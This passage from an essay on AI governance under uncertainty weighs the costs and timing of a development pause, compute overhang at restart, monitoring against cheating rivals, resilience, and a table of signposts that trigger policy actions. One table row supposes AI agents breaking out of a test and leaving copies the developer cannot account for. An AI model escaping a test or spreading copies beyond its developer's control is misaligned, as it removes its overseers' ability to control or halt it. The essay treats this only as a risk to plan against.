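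The value of a pause depends mainly on what people do with the time. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of keeping existing ones in use, and a pause stops only the first. In Gan's scenario, if a government slows capability research so that the final system arrives a year late, but safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises by about 5 percentage points. This is because people spend longer living with each dangerous model.

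The idle chips could serve customers, which would bring in revenue but do little for safety, or they could be moved to safety research, which would leave customers with less. Under Gan's plan for a year of pure safety research, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two years. A milder plan with seven and a half months of pure safety research reduces the loss to 4% but, if the research is as productive as Gan assumes, leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe instead of 2%. These figures come from a stylised scenario, but any real pause would involve the same kind of trade-off.

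Someone also has to decide when the pause is over. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, suggests stating the condition in advance and resuming when it becomes possible to build provably safe AI. Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is safe, so this pause might never end. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers resume once they reach certain safety thresholds, and considers leaving the decision to pause to each developer, to the developers as a group, or to a scheme with a single auditor. The auditor seems the best judge of when to resume, because developers lose money for as long as the pause lasts. But the auditor would need a government willing to enforce decisions that developers dislike.

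*What happens after we stop AI?* argues that the lack of a plan should not hold up a pause, because "the house is on fire". That argument is fair for an emergency stop of a few weeks, but the terms of a longer pause are easier to settle before anyone knows which company or country will be ready first.

Rivals may also be able to keep such an agreement for only a limited time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After two years, a follower that cheated could catch the leader in less than six months, down from 12 at the start, which leaves little time to discover the cheating and respond. In the main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and joint safety research extends it to about 25. Plan A's pause is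 meant to last five years. The figures depend on assumed national interests, but they suggest that a long pause needs either very cheap monitoring or a limit on new chips.

The overhang makes the restart dangerous too. On Gan's assumptions, developers would have enough extra compute after a two-year pause to do research four times as fast as before. To resume at the original speed, they would have to limit research to about 3% of their compute. Inspectors would therefore have to stay after the pause and let that share rise slowly.

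*AI Breakout Time* offers a sensible way to set the limit at each stage. Regulators would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted abilities to gravely dangerous ones, and keep that time above an agreed minimum. When a better algorithm shortened that time, they would tighten the limit. The estimate would be hard to make, but it measures how much warning regulators would have, which they need to know.

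### What different people can do

Governments should begin with measures that are useful in every scenario. A ministry that puts its records in order and trains its staff will get more out of AI whether or not the models improve. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) stresses that adopting AI means changing routines, data practices and organisational culture, not just buying software. In defence, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt, avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep its later options open, rather than stake everything on winning the race or slow it down. This amounts to robust planning, although it gives up the option of a slowdown.

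For safety researchers, the branches differ mainly in how long results stay relevant. A study of today's models would stay relevant after a plateau, but if progress stays fast, a three-year project may describe models that nobody uses any more. A pause would suddenly free up chips. In Gan's scenario, safety research normally gets 5% of a developer's compute and capability research gets half, so stopping capability research could give safety research 11 times as much compute. By the formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*, safety research would then progress only about 2.2 times as fast, because it also needs things other than chips. Researchers could improve on that by training more people and designing large experiments before any pause begins.

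Investors can ask whether a project would repay its debts if models never got better than they are now. At the recent rate of improvement, a three-year-old chip competes with new ones that offer 2.2 times as much computing for the same money, so a loan that runs much longer than the chips stay competitive is a bet on growing demand. That bet may suit some investors. Robustness suits a pension fund much better than it suits an entrepreneur who will risk a great deal for a few huge gains, for whom Lempert and colleagues point out that it is the wrong goal.

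Jobs are likely to change even if AI development plateaus or pauses. GO-Science expects routine tasks to become more automated even in futures with less capable AI, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would keep current AI in use. A pause would mainly protect work that today's models cannot do. Savings would help workers in any scenario, and a short course that pays off within two years is safer than a long, expensive qualification for a single task, because nobody can say which work AI will still be unable to do in ten years.

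### The argument for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they think both AI executives and many of their fiercest critics pay too much attention to capabilities. They expect people and organisations to adapt slowly. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs many defences besides alignment. In their view, the most neglected is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover.

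They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, as in the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want people to ask how to make trials faster. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research alone, because in one of their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote.

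The case for resilience is strong because it helps in all four branches. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is safer whether the next attack comes from an old model or a new one. Resilience is neglected because, as *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues, everyone shares the benefits, while the costs fall on the few who must slow down or keep spare capacity. Companies will therefore provide too little of it unless governments pay for it or require it.

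The main reply is that the two mistakes are not equally bad. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that governance and alignment research are urgently needed. A country that prepares for fast progress has wasted money and perhaps delayed some useful products if AI stalls, but one that prepares for slow progress may have no chance to correct the mistake if AI advances quickly. In the regret table, waiting has a regret of 50 points under rapid progress, whereas the strictest preparation has a regret of 30 in a plateau.

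This reply defeats the case for waiting, but it only partly answers Kapoor and colleagues, who want a great deal of preparation. Its strongest point is that institutional reforms often take years, during which AI could become far more capable. Resilience is a good first priority, but it cannot replace the ability to stop, because it would do little against an AI system that could defeat every defence at once. The asymmetry does not justify every precaution either, since harsh rules can be hard to remove, as the history of nuclear power suggests.

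### Signposts and the actions they should trigger

Coastal planners face a similar timing problem. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018) distinguishes an early signal, a trigger at which planners must act to leave enough time for the response, and the harmful threshold they want to avoid. If a government needs a year to introduce emergency inspections, and models' time horizons double every four months, those horizons will grow eightfold while it prepares. The government should therefore begin when time horizons reach an eighth of the level it wants to avoid.

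Mengesha notes that a trigger that gives a false alarm damages credibility and creates pressure to relax standards, while one that misses a real problem lets harm build up. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans before a crisis. They might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. That would help with the most predictable failure, in which people explain away a trigger when following it would require a sacrifice.

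The thresholds below are starting points for a government to adjust, based on the trends and estimates of late 2026.

| Signpost | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons on one fixed set of hard tasks | less than a quarter of the level the recent trend implies, at two or more developers | check that nobody is pausing or withholding models, then stop new public spending on computing and move the money to protection against existing AI |
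| Doubling time of time horizons | eight months or longer, over a full year | spread out computing contracts and extend the deadlines of safety programmes, but keep the inspectors |
| Capital spending plans of the four largest spenders | two of them cut next year's plans by a fifth or more | test whether banks and pension funds could survive defaults, and expect slower growth in compute one to two years later |
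| Independent estimates of how much AI speeds up research at a frontier developer | even the low end of the range exceeds a doubling | require government approval for the next training run and start emergency inspections |
| AI agents that break out of a test | the developer cannot account for every copy within three days | halt that developer's training until outside evaluators have found the cause |
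| US–China talks | each side lets the other inspect a large data centre | register all large chip clusters at home and fund the safety experiments already prepared for a pause |
| Time a cheating rival would need to catch up during a pause | less than seven months | limit new chips or pay for more monitoring, and if neither is possible, begin a supervised restart |
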